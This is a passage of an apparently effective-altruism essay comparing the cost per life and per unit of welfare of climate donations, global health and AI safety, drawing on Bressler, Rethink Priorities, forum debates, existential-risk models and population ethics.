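Bressler (2025) has since rebuilt the calculation in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, using a newer model that covers 184 countries and runs to 2300. He finds one death per 7,309 tonnes if people cope better with heat as they get richer, for example by buying air conditioning, and one per 2,542 tonnes if they stay as vulnerable as they are now. With adaptation, the yearly deaths from a tonne emitted today peak in 2041 and then decline, while without it they keep rising until 2166.

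Counting other causes of death could raise the estimated death toll a lot, but estimates that include them are much rougher. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, includes hunger, disease and violence, and guesses that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will eventually cause a billion premature deaths, give or take a factor of three. That is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of CO2. This is close to Bressler's first estimate, but the two don't support each other, because Parncutt's is an average over all emissions and includes causes that Bressler leaves out.

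### Dollars per life

At $1 per tonne, saving a life through climate work would cost between about $2,500 and $9,300 on these figures. Rethink Priorities allow for a somewhat higher cost per tonne. They count heat deaths and deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels, and their median result is about $10,000 per life.

That result depends on how the charity averts its tonnes, because some methods also reduce air pollution. Closing a coal plant cleans the air nearby and saves lives almost at once. Protecting a forest keeps the same amount of CO2 out of the atmosphere but removes no soot, so a fund that mostly supports forests would save fewer lives per tonne than that result implies.

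Rethink Priorities compared the $10,000 with the cost of saving a life at Coefficient Giving's funding bar, which was about $1,600 for adults and $2,550 for children under five. They concluded that climate can't compete with global health if only lives count. In July 2026, after these calculations, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the bar would fall by half. A lower bar means accepting a higher cost per life, so the comparable figures are now about $3,200 and $5,100. Climate is still two to three times as expensive, down from four to six times.

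For AI, the cost per life saved is the cost of reducing extinction risk by one basis point, divided by the 820,000 expected deaths this prevents. The earlier figure of 800,000 has been updated to reflect a population of 8.2 billion.

| Donation | Assumption | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $100 million per basis point | $122 |
| AI safety | $1 billion per basis point | $1,220 |
| Global health, old bar | Adults and under-fives | $1,600 to $2,550 |
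| Climate, Bressler 2025 | $1 per tonne, no further adaptation | $2,542 |
| Global health, new bar | Adults and under-fives | $3,200 to $5,100 |
| Climate, Bressler 2021 | $1 per tonne, 4.1°C | $4,434 |
| Climate, Bressler 2025 | $1 per tonne, with adaptation | $7,309 |
| Climate, Bressler 2021 | $1 per tonne, 2.4°C | $9,318 |
| Climate, Rethink Priorities | $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne, with air pollution | About $10,000 |
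| AI safety | $20 billion per basis point | $24,400 |

AI safety and climate break even at about $8 billion per basis point. Almost all cost estimates for AI safety are lower. The $20 billion in the last row was Cotra's conservative figure for biosecurity, so it is a pessimistic estimate for AI, but a donor who believed it should prefer the climate fund.

At $100 million per basis point of existential risk, AI safety saves about 80 times as many expected lives per dollar as the climate fund does on Rethink Priorities' figure. The ratio was 37,000 when both were measured in existential risk. It falls because counting lives includes the heat deaths that the climate fund prevents. If climate change adds one basis point of existential risk in total, that risk accounts for one expected death per 4.5 million tonnes emitted, while heat causes one every few thousand tonnes.

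The comparison still depends heavily on the cost per tonne. If a dollar averts 2,340 tonnes, as in Grilo's analysis, and every 4,434 tonnes causes one death, the Founders Pledge fund would save a life for less than $2 and be far more cost-effective than AI safety. Another reason to doubt Grilo's figure is that it implies the fund's $86 million of grants would save 45 million people, more than half of the temperature deaths that Bressler expects this century.

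### Whose deaths are these?

The comparison so far favours climate in one respect, because it includes anyone who dies by 2100 or 2300 on the climate side but only people alive today on the AI side. In Bressler's newer model with adaptation, half the deaths come more than 100 years after the emission, when almost everyone alive today will already have died. If we counted only people alive today on both sides, the climate fund's cost per life would at least double.

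Another adjustment lowers the estimate for AI safety. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, might leave most people alive, so a conversion into deaths assigns no value to preventing them. If only half the existential risk from AI is extinction risk, each basis point is worth 410,000 lives and the break-even price falls to about $4 billion. At $100 million per basis point, though, AI safety falls behind the climate fund only if less than about 1.2% of the risk is extinction risk. AI safety work may also prevent disasters that kill millions without threatening humanity's future, and the 820,000 figure doesn't include those deaths.

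Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. Coefficient Giving's new bar is equivalent to $100 per year of healthy life, so the $3,200 and $5,100 above correspond to 32 years for an adult and 51 for a small child. In an extinction, people now alive would lose about 40 years each on average. If the typical person killed by heat lost 10 years, a climate donation that saved a life for $10,000 would cost $1,000 per year of life, ten times the new bar. The 10 years is an invented number, but a donor who cares about years of life needs to know the real one.

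### Putting a price on the harm from a tonne

Climate donations do better when measured in money than in lives, because a monetary measure also includes lost harvests and property. How much better depends mainly on the weight given to different people's losses.

Bressler shows this by holding the physical damage fixed and changing only the valuation. In his model, 83% of the deaths are in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) method values a life in proportion to the income of the country where the person dies, and gives a social cost of $237 per tonne. Valuing every life at the world average raises it to $380. If a dollar also counts for more when a poor person loses it, the social cost is $3,567, measured by what a dollar is worth to an average American. Giving extra priority to the worst off raises it further to $11,839, which is 50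 times the EPA-method figure. By comparison, the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much to discount the future changes the result by a factor of four.

Global health funders have a unit that counts poor people's losses more heavily. Coefficient Giving measures its grants in "Coefficient Giving dollars", a common unit for gains in health and income. One of these dollars is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The weighting is logarithmic, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so giving $1 to someone who lives on $500 a year is worth 100 Coefficient Giving dollars. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000.

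Rethink Priorities converted the social cost of carbon into this unit. They started from $195 per tonne, the estimate from a model called GIVE, which covers temperature deaths, sea level rise, energy use and farming. They then made four changes:

- every life counts the same, wherever and whenever the person dies
- economic losses have logarithmic weights, so the poor's losses count for more
- a harm doesn't count for less merely because it happens later, which economists call a zero rate of pure time preference
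- deaths from air pollution go on the bill

The estimated benefit of averting a tonne was about 1,600 Coefficient Giving dollars, or six days of healthy life. If the median cost of averting a tonne is about $2, each dollar given to a climate fund returns about 800 Coefficient Giving dollars of benefit, written 800x.

Stein's summary of the study is consistent with the study's return of about 800x. He says that grants at Coefficient Giving's old bar of 2,000x did about 2.5 times as much good as climate grants, and 2,000 divided by 2.5 is 800. However, he puts the reweighted social cost of a tonne higher than the study does, at over $2,000, which would seem to imply a higher return.

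### Tipping points and growth

Rethink Priorities then added two kinds of damage that GIVE leaves out because the evidence for their size is weaker. The first was tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, which releases greenhouse gas that causes further thawing. A model of eight such processes suggests they raise the social cost by about 25%, which brings the return to 1,000x.

The other addition, the effect of warming on economic growth, matters more. Most models assume that a drought or a heatwave lowers a country's output for a while but doesn't change how fast the economy grows afterwards. Some economists think that warming also slows growth, and the difference compounds. If growth falls from 2% a year to 1.9%, the economy is about 9% smaller after a century than it would have been. Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have called it "absurd" for standard models to ignore this possibility. Rethink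 Priorities account for it with a multiplier of 2 to 5, which gives a range of 2,000x to 5,000x.

When the study came out, climate donations needed both additions to reach the old bar of 2,000x. With the bar now at 1,000x, tipping points alone are enough, and the basic estimate of 800x is close. Stein concludes that climate funds are now competitive with global health, and two to five times as good if warming slows growth.

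Half of that improvement comes from Coefficient Giving's decision to lower its bar, which had nothing to do with climate. It did so mostly because it expects much more money for global health in future and wants to spend faster now. It says this money depends on some extremely volatile assets and may never arrive, so the bar could rise again. Stein expects the bar to fall further, because he thinks staff at AI companies will give a lot to global health and little to climate, so health charities will run out of their best projects before climate charities do.

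A donor who gives through GiveWell also faces a higher standard than 1,000x. GiveWell (2026) currently funds programmes that are at least 6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Coefficient Giving calculates that its 1,000x is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell's 6 is about 1,300x, well above the 800x for climate.

### The argument over the 22nd century

Stein's summary, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 August 2026, started a dispute about the social cost of carbon. Stein is on Rethink Priorities' board, and the study covers his own fund. His main critic was Ackva, whose fund would also benefit if donors believed the study.

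Ackva objected to the emissions projections behind GIVE's social cost, which come from a 2022 paper by Rennert and colleagues. In its median scenario, he said, the world still emits close to 20 billion tonnes a year in 2100, and high emissions continue well into the 23rd century. He found it implausible that a world much richer than ours, and suffering from climate damage, would not have switched to clean energy. Assuming too much warming makes every averted tonne look more valuable. He thought this alone might inflate the result by a factor of five or more, which would reduce the 800x to 160x or less.

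Stein replied that the paper is mainstream and that the EPA under Biden adopted its estimate. When he tried a more optimistic emissions scenario in an online calculator, the social cost fell only 15%, from $185 to $158. Ackva answered that government use is no evidence that an estimate is right, since governments want social costs that justify their policies. He also pointed out that the calculator's lowest discount rate is 2% a year, which shrinks harm in the 22nd century by more than 75%. Stein's test therefore gives little weight to the damage Ackva was complaining about. Ackva used the AI model Claude to calculate that, without discounting, 96% of the damage would come after 2100.

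Stein then corrected him on a technical point. Rethink Priorities set pure time preference to zero but still discounted future income, because people will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Tom Vargas, who wrote the study with Abbie Clare, explained that with logarithmic weights this makes the discount rate equal to the growth rate.

The correction is right about the 96%, but it is a weaker answer to Ackva than it seems, because the 22nd century still matters a great deal in the calculation. With logarithmic weights, losing 3% of your income is equally bad whether you are rich or poor. The discount only cancels the growth of the economy, so if climate damage takes 3% of everyone's income in 2150, it counts as much per person as a 3% loss in 2050. Deaths are not discounted at all.

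Bressler's newer model uses the same emissions projections, so it gives a rough idea of how much deaths after 2100 add to the toll. With adaptation, 10 million tonnes emitted in 2025 cause 1,370 deaths by 2300, and never more than about 7 in a year. At most 40% of those deaths can therefore happen by 2100, and ignoring the later ones would cut the toll by a factor of about 2.5. Stein has heard from Coefficient Giving staff that their unpublished calculation stops at around 2100 and gives about 700 per tonne, less than half of Rethink Priorities' 1,600.

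So a factor of two or three seems more likely than five, unless the model also greatly overestimates warming before 2100. Ackva himself called its assumptions for this century only mildly pessimistic. A factor of 2.5 would still lower the return from 800x to 320x. Tipping points would raise that to 400x, and climate would then need a growth multiplier of 2.5 to reach even the new bar.

Clare answered that the study's purpose was to show what a donor would have to believe for climate to compete with global health. She and Vargas aren't committed to any one social cost. She still considers the Rennert estimate a sensible middle ground, because the 2023 version of DICE gives about $66 per tonne and one recent paper that includes growth effects gives more than $1,000.

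Grilo raised a separate problem with the deaths in that estimate, citing a critique by the economist David Friedman. Temperature deaths make up $90 of the $185, but the calculation ignores that richer people cope better with heat. After correcting for this and for the pattern of warming, Friedman puts the figure for those deaths at $17 to $37, which would lower the total to between $112 and $132. Bressler's results support this objection, since adaptation cuts his estimated death toll by almost two thirds.

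### Counting growth on one side only

The commenter Alex Novikau noticed that the study counts effects on growth for climate but not for global health. A child who survives malaria, stays healthy and finishes school may help her country's economy grow faster. Vargas agreed that the study treated the two differently. He said that GiveWell includes some indirect effects of this kind. But from a quick look at the research, he saw no strong evidence on whether health programmes raise or lower growth overall, while the climate studies at least agreed on the direction.

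This is a reasonable defence of including the effect for climate, but it doesn't justify treating the effect as zero for health. If health programmes also deserved a multiplier of 2, climate's multiplier would give it no advantage. Vargas also admitted that the climate multipliers come from studies with different discount rates and without logarithmic weights, so multiplying them by Rethink Priorities' social cost could give a figure that is too high or too low. Without any growth effects, climate reaches 1,000x at most, so the claim that it clearly beats global health depends on including those effects.

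The comparison with AI is lopsided in the same way, because a count of expected deaths leaves out the slower growth that would follow an AI disaster that left humanity alive but poorer.

### Would AI-driven growth shrink climate damage?

If AI makes the world very rich this century, people in 2150 may be able to protect themselves from almost any heat, and the late damage in these models could mostly disappear. Another commenter, Stan Pinsent, argued that anyone who expects this should be wary of counting harm beyond the next hundred years. Clare was less optimistic about the people most exposed, such as farmers in poor countries. Stein expects emissions to be near zero by 2100 but thinks the warming will keep doing damage for centuries.

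Denkenberger suggested a simple correction that cuts the social cost of carbon to about a fifth of the usual estimate. He has seen well-informed people put the chance that AI "fizzles" over the next few decades at 20%. In the other 80% of cases, he supposes that very capable AI either solves the climate problem or causes a catastrophe, so a tonne emitted now does no lasting harm. This correction lowers climate's 800x to 160x, and even with tipping points and the upper growth multiplier, climate only just reaches 1,000x. He said the true reduction is smaller, because the AI might arrive later and cutting carbon might still bring some benefit.

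His correction affects the estimates for climate donations much more than those for global health. A bed net bought this year prevents deaths in the next few years, before AI has had much time to change the world, while most of the benefit from averting a tonne of emissions comes decades later.

Faster growth could also make climate damage worse. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to the DICE model and considers a modest boom, like the one from earlier information technology, and a much larger one, like an industrial revolution. In the modest case, however, the social cost of carbon in 2025 falls from $84 per tonne in DICE without AI to $61. Almost all of the reduction comes from the assumption that AI helps people adapt, for instance through better flood warnings. Without it, the social cost is $83.

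In the larger boom, the economy is growing at 4.1% a year by 2100, more than twice as fast as without AI. With today's weak climate policies, the planet warms by 4.2°C, and the social cost in 2100 is $4,107 per tonne instead of $492. But Ackva's complaint applies even more strongly to this scenario, because an enormously rich world still does very little to cut its emissions. When Ye and colleagues use the model's optimal carbon tax, the social cost in 2100 is $557, and emissions reach net zero by then.

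The $4,107 figure also overstates the harm in Rethink Priorities' terms. DICE treats damage as a share of output, so a larger economy loses more dollars from the same warming. With logarithmic weights, a dollar lost by someone in that richer economy counts for very little. AI-driven growth probably lowers the value of averting a tonne of emissions, but by less than Denkenberger's factor of five unless the AI also solves climate change for everyone.

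### A value of life and the price of saving one

For AI, the best-known calculation in money is by the economist Charles Jones. He counts only people who are already alive and values an American life at $10 million, a common figure in US safety policy. Someone who values their life at that much should be willing to pay 1% of that amount, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. GDP per person in the US is about $85,000 a year, so removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than a year's output. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise, that is 5% to 10% of income a year.

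This is the most people should be willing to pay if the money removes the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how well spending works, which Jones has to guess. In his main case, half of the 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. That is a reduction of 25 basis points for about $29 trillion, or more than $1 trillion per basis point, 10,000 times the central price for AI safety donations.

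The January 2025 draft concludes that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years in this case. That looks too high under Jones's assumptions. Ten years at 15.8% costs 1.58 years of GDP, but he values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The model seems to measure the benefit in years and the cost in ten-year periods. If both were measured in years, the first dollar would return about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

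AI safety can still be a good investment after this correction, but that depends heavily on the price of reducing the risk. One basis point of risk to 340 million Americans is 34,000 expected deaths, which are worth $340 billion at $10 million each. Preventing them wouldn't justify spending $1 trillion, but it would justify spending $100 million, because the benefit would be 3,400 times the cost.

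Jones's $10 million is what a life is worth to an American, so comparing it directly with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through a good charity is misleading. At $10 million per life, an AI project that removes a basis point of risk for $20 billion returns 410 times its cost and passes any government's cost-benefit test, but the same money would save almost five times as many people through the charity.

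Using a different dollar value for a life on each side of the comparison is worse. Suppose AI safety costs $1 billion per basis point of risk reduced, and climate costs $1 per tonne, with one death per 4,434 tonnes. The AI donation then saves a life for $1,220 and the climate donation for $4,434, so AI safety is 3.6 times as good. If we value lives at $10 million on the AI side and $5,000 on the climate side, AI safety appears to be 7,300 times as good. The error is a factor of 2,000, and it would be just as large in climate's favour if we swapped the two values.

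### Both in Coefficient Giving dollars

To avoid this, we can measure both causes in Coefficient Giving dollars, the unit that Rethink Priorities used for climate. Extinction would take about 40 years of healthy life from each of 8.2 billion people, and a healthy year is worth 100,000 of these dollars. One basis point of extinction risk is therefore worth about 3.3 trillion of them.

| Donation | Assumption | Return per dollar |
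|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $20 billion per basis point | 160x |
| Climate | Rethink Priorities, a fifth of the damage (Denkenberger) | 160x |
| Climate | Rethink Priorities, damage 2.5 times lower | 320x |
| Climate | Rethink Priorities, basic result | 800x |
| Global health | Coefficient Giving's new bar | 1,000x |
| Climate | With tipping points | 1,000x |
| Climate | With tipping points and low growth effect | 2,000x |
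| AI safety | $1 billion per basis point | 3,300x |
| Climate | With tipping points and high growth effect | 5,000x |
| AI safety | $100 million per basis point | 33,000x |

At the central price and on Rethink Priorities' basic result, AI safety does about 40 times as much good per dollar as climate. Climate can do more good per dollar on this scale, which was hardly possible when the unit was existential risk. It does so if warming strongly slows growth, AI safety costs at least $1 billion per basis point, and Ackva's objection is wrong. The first two assumptions are within the range that the sources support, though neither is the most likely value.

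A donor also shouldn't choose the climate and AI figures separately, since both depend on how powerful AI becomes. Suppose that the 33,000x assumes an 80% chance of very powerful AI, and that Denkenberger is right that tonnes matter only in the other 20% of cases. Climate then returns 160x, and AI safety is about 200 times as good. A sceptic who gives very powerful AI only a 20% chance should cut AI safety's return to about 8,200x and raise climate's to 640x. AI safety is then still about 13 times as good, but including tipping points and the high growth effect lowers the ratio to 2.

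## Which value judgments does the common unit contain?

Using central figures, AI safety's advantage over climate falls from about 37,000 times to about 40 times when the unit changes from basis points of existential risk to Coefficient Giving dollars. Most of the drop comes from moral judgments about which losses count and how much weight each one gets. A donor who counts in basis points values each one equally, regardless of which catastrophe is involved or when it might happen, and gives no credit for any other benefit. Some of the moral disagreements behind the choice of unit affect both causes equally, so they don't change the comparison.

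### What a basis point is worth

People disagree greatly about how much future humanity has to lose. Ord devised a simple model of this in unpublished work. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018; later papers cite the author as Tom Adamczewski) sets out the model in detail, and *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, works out its consequences.

The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and that nothing after extinction has value. Muñoz Morán lists the remaining assumptions in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*: a project cuts the risk by some fraction, but only in the present century, and a century is the shortest period in the model.

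Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Each century it survives adds v, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The project therefore adds

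fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Sittler quotes Ord's explanation that there is little future to save when the risk is high and little risk to remove when it is low, with "no sweet spot between these extremes".

A basis point is an absolute reduction in risk, so r doesn't cancel here. Setting fr to 1/10,000 makes one basis point worth v/(10,000r). At 20% risk that is v/2,000, or about 18 days of human existence. At 0.1% it is v/10, or ten years. Contrary to what most people would guess, someone who expects 20% risk in every century should therefore value a basis point 200 times less than someone who expects 0.1%.

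Sittler lets the present century's risk differ from the rest and shows that the r in this formula is the risk in later centuries. A donor can therefore think that AI makes this century very dangerous and still put a high value on a basis point, if the risk falls soon afterwards. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. In one set of examples from *High risk, low reward*, risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts for 20. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, though he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end it.

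Others object to assuming a constant high risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that nobody should be very confident either way about humanity lasting a billion years. Sittler is less convinced by this. If humanity has to survive the invention of 500 technologies, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving them all is less than 1%. But when a donor is unsure about r, the low estimates have the most influence on the average value of a basis point. A donor who thinks r is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% should value a basis point at about five years, the average of 18 days and ten years.

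### What cancels

These value judgments don't matter when a donor compares one basis point with another from the same century. If AI safety and climate donations both reduce this century's risk, each basis point is worth v/(10,000r), which cancels out of the ratio. Donors who value a basis point at 18 days or at ten years should therefore accept the same ratio of 37,000, if they agree about the prices.

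Future centuries may be worth more than this one because more people live in them or live better, but assumptions about this growth also cancel out because they affect both causes equally. In another example from *High risk, low reward*, the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, and the hundredth 10,000 times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the first century if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

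Background risk, all the dangers a project doesn't address, mostly cancels out of the comparison as well. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines an estimate that a very large biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. This is a serious objection to the programme, but it applies to both climate and AI safety work.

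A similar cancellation happens without counting future people. Jones notes that his formula for spending on AI risk would also work for climate change. It puts the same value on people's remaining years of life for both causes, at least if both catastrophes would happen at the same time.

The size of the future does matter when the alternative is saving lives now. A century with 8.2 billion people contains 820 billion years of life, so reducing existential risk by one basis point saves an expected 410 million life-years if later centuries each carry a 20% risk, and 82 billion if they carry 0.1%. At $3.7 trillion per basis point, a climate donation costs about $9,000 per life-year in the first case and $45 in the second, counting only its effect on existential risk. Coefficient Giving's bar for global health is $100 per year of healthy life. A climate donor who cares only about existential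 risk should therefore prefer malaria nets at 20% risk and the climate fund at 0.1%. AI safety, at $100 million per basis point, costs less than 25 cents per life-year in both cases.

### Future people and ordinary deaths

The size of the future also becomes relevant again to the comparison with AI once the donor counts the ordinary deaths that climate work prevents, because the weight they give existential risk relative to those deaths depends on how much they value people who don't exist yet.

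On the total view in population ethics, creating a person who lives happily for 50 years is as good as adding 50 happy years to someone's life (Lewis 2018, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*). People who hold this view often begin from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second was many times worse, because it also prevents every life that would have followed. Longtermists go further and argue that effects on the far future matter most in choosing what to do today.

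In *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, Grilo worked out what the total view implies for a tonne of emissions. He assumed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time, each living for 100 years, over an expected 10 billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ future lives. At 0.275 basis points of existential risk per trillion tonnes, averting one tonne saves 27.5 lives in expectation. Bressler's first estimate of temperature deaths is 0.000226 per tonne, so the benefit through existential risk is about 120,000 times as large. Grilo concluded that including ordinary deaths would hardly change his results.

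His ratio depends on several assumptions:

- every existential catastrophe is an extinction
- if humanity survives this century, it can expect 10 billion more years
- future lives are as good as the ones that heat cuts short, and creating one counts as much as saving one
- the only ordinary harm from a tonne is temperature deaths before 2100
- saving someone from heat has no effect on how many people live later

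The assumption that humanity lasts 10 billion years matters most. In the constant-risk model, humanity can expect to last that long only if the extinction risk is about 1 in 100 million per century. The table below changes the number of lives at stake, keeps Grilo's other assumptions, and prices climate work at $1 per tonne and AI safety at $100 million per basis point.

| Who counts | Lives at stake in an extinction | Deaths through existential risk for each temperature death | AI safety's advantage over climate |
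|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 0.001 | 36 times |
| Everyone, 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 0.006 | 220 times |
| Everyone, 0.1% risk per century | 10 trillion | 1.2 | 20,000 times |
| Everyone, Grilo's 10 billion years | 10¹⁸ | 120,000 | 36,000 times |

If existential risk is a constant 20% per century, the temperature deaths from a tonne of emissions outweigh its existential risk by more than 100 to 1. At 0.1% per century, which implies a much larger expected future, the two are about equal. The larger the future, the less temperature deaths matter relative to existential risk, so AI safety's advantage rises from a factor of 36 to 36,000. It levels off there because temperature deaths have become negligible and the comparison depends only on how many basis points of existential risk each donation removes.

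A donor who gives Grilo's future only a 1% chance still ends up near the bottom of the table, with 10¹⁶ expected lives and existential risk outweighing temperature deaths by about 1,200 to 1. Thorstad's reply to this kind of reasoning is that 1% is a bold claim. In *Three mistakes* he points out that even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires existential risk to fall to one or two in a million per century, when many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Grilo himself has come to doubt multiplying small reductions in risk by an astronomical future. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* he says he used to do this, and shows that it can lead to a figure of about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar.

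The last assumption in the list also favours AI. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that anyone who counts the distant future should also count the descendants of people saved today, and estimates that each life saved affects 93 more people. It projects that humanity will last another 8,200 years, with about a trillion people still to come. If those trillion people are counted, AI safety donations are about 3,900 times as cost-effective as climate donations when heat deaths are assumed to prevent no further lives, but only about 47 times as cost-effective when each is assumed to prevent 93.

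This probably goes too far. A person who dies of heat at 75 would usually have had no more children, and long-run population may depend more on how many children people want than on how many people die early. But if deaths today do permanently reduce the population, AI safety loses much of the advantage it gets from counting future people.

### When the risk comes

Lowering the risk in 2090 by one basis point achieves less than lowering the risk in 2035 by the same amount, because humanity first has to survive until 2090. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2050, and a climate donation lowers the risk in the second half of the century by one basis point if humanity survives until then. The chance of surviving until then is 90%, so the donation lowers the overall risk by 0.9 basis points. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 50%, the reduction would be 0.5 basis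 points.

The same adjustment reduces the AI donation's estimated benefit far less. If the later climate risk is 10 basis points, removing one basis point of AI risk still lowers overall risk by 0.999 basis points. Few published climate estimates are explicit about whether they already account for earlier catastrophes, and a donor who adjusts one that does would be correcting for them twice.

If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, the climate risk itself could also change. Denkenberger supposes that in 80% of cases, very capable AI will either solve the climate problem or cause a catastrophe. A later climate basis point would then be worth only a fifth as much as an early one, and the price at $1 per tonne would rise from $3.7 trillion to about $18 trillion.

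Timing can also favour climate. Warming lasts for centuries, but estimates of climate risk mostly cover only this century. If a tonne of emissions adds the same small risk in each of the next five centuries, averting it is worth 3.4 times as much as in Grilo's calculation if background risk is 20% per century, and five times as much if it is 0.1%. Muñoz Morán therefore makes the duration of the effect a separate input, contrasting a limit on AI computing power that a new government might repeal after five years with an asteroid shield that might last for thousands of years. However, if humanity faces the danger from the arrival of advanced AI only once, a short-lived law that gets us through it could be as valuable as a permanent one.

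These adjustments raise or lower the ratio by a factor of about five. That matters a lot to a donor who thinks the two causes are similarly cost-effective, but very little to one who starts from a ratio of 37,000.

### What kind of catastrophe

Sittler complains that the term "existential risk" covers several different outcomes. He writes the value of the future as the sum, over all future periods, of the product of three quantities: the probability that humanity reaches the period, the number of beings alive then who matter morally, and how good their lives are on average. Extinction reduces the probability to zero. Failing to settle other planets keeps the number of beings low. A permanent and brutal dictatorship lowers the average quality of life, possibly below zero, which would make it worse than extinction.

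Climate catastrophes are more likely than most other catastrophes to leave survivors. Suppose a war over failing harvests destroys civilisation, and the survivors never rebuild. If a tenth as many people live lives half as good, the world keeps 5% of its value, and preventing the collapse is worth 95% as much as preventing extinction. If the world keeps half its value, preventing the collapse is worth 50% as much. A donor could correct for this by multiplying each basis point by the share of value lost, but on these figures the correction is at most a factor of two.

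If AI systems kill everyone and carry on without us, the size of the loss depends on what those systems are like. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which Thorstad quotes, refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the systems might count as such life. If they had experiences as valuable as ours, the universe might lose little in the long run, though 8.2 billion people would still have died. If they had no experiences, everything of value would be gone, and if they suffered, the outcome would be worse than an empty planet.

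Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI successors would be as valuable as human descendants, and otherwise expects them to have no value. Reducing extinction risk from AI by one basis point is then worth 80% as much as the same reduction in extinction risk from climate. To cancel out a 37,000-fold gap in favor of AI safety, the donor would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the successors would be as valuable as our descendants. The possibility that the successors would suffer makes reducing AI risk worth more. Views about the successors' value therefore matter less for choosing between climate and AI than for choosing among AI safety projects, since preventing AI systems from suffering and preventing them from killing us may require different work.

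The comparison also assumes that the future is good on balance. If it is bad, preventing extinction does harm, and AI safety work does 37,000 times as much of that harm per dollar as climate work. A donor who believed the future was bad would favour the climate fund for the deaths it prevents now.

### People who exist and people who might

Many people reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so creating happy people has little or no value in itself. Extinction is still terrible for the people who die in it.

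Lewis used 2018 figures to estimate how many years of life extinction would take from people alive at the time. The world's 7.6 billion people had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each would lose about 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a project that removes one hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. The project would then cost between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. That is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much of what rich countries spend on healthcare.

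His estimate covers extinction risk in general and uses a high price. Spending $1 billion to remove one hundredth of a 1 in 10,000 annual risk works out at $100 billion per basis point, which is 1,000 times the central price for AI safety. At that central price of $100 million per basis point, his method gives about $4 per life-year. A donor with a person-affecting view can therefore still prefer AI safety to global health on price alone, without counting future generations.

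This view removes most of the gap between climate and AI but leaves AI ahead, as in the first row of the table. How far ahead depends on which people count, and some versions include only people alive now. Lewis notes that this makes near-term risks much more important than later ones, because more of today's people will have died by the time the later ones arrive. These versions therefore give less weight to climate, since both its existential risk and many of its heat deaths come late.

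Other versions also count people who will exist whatever we do, so that a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still harms its victims. But Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that almost any large action, including climate policy, changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations an entirely different set of people exists. Taken strictly, the view then implies that high emissions harm hardly anyone born in the 22nd century, because those particular people would not otherwise have existed. Most of its defenders try to avoid this conclusion, for example by comparing how well off each generation is regardless of who belongs to it, which restores the value of climate work.

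A third, asymmetric version gives weight to future lives that are bad but none to future lives that are good. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that in practice this means preventing suffering above all else, and another thought it should make people favour extinction. This version doesn't clearly favour either cause. Climate work keeps some people from miserable lives, and some AI safety work might prevent futures full of suffering, but work that only prevents extinction could count as harmful.

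In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds what people alive today could gain if AI goes well. He supposes that superintelligent AI would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. In a reply below the paper's online version, he says he would not call this the correct moral stance, only one component of a more plausible view.

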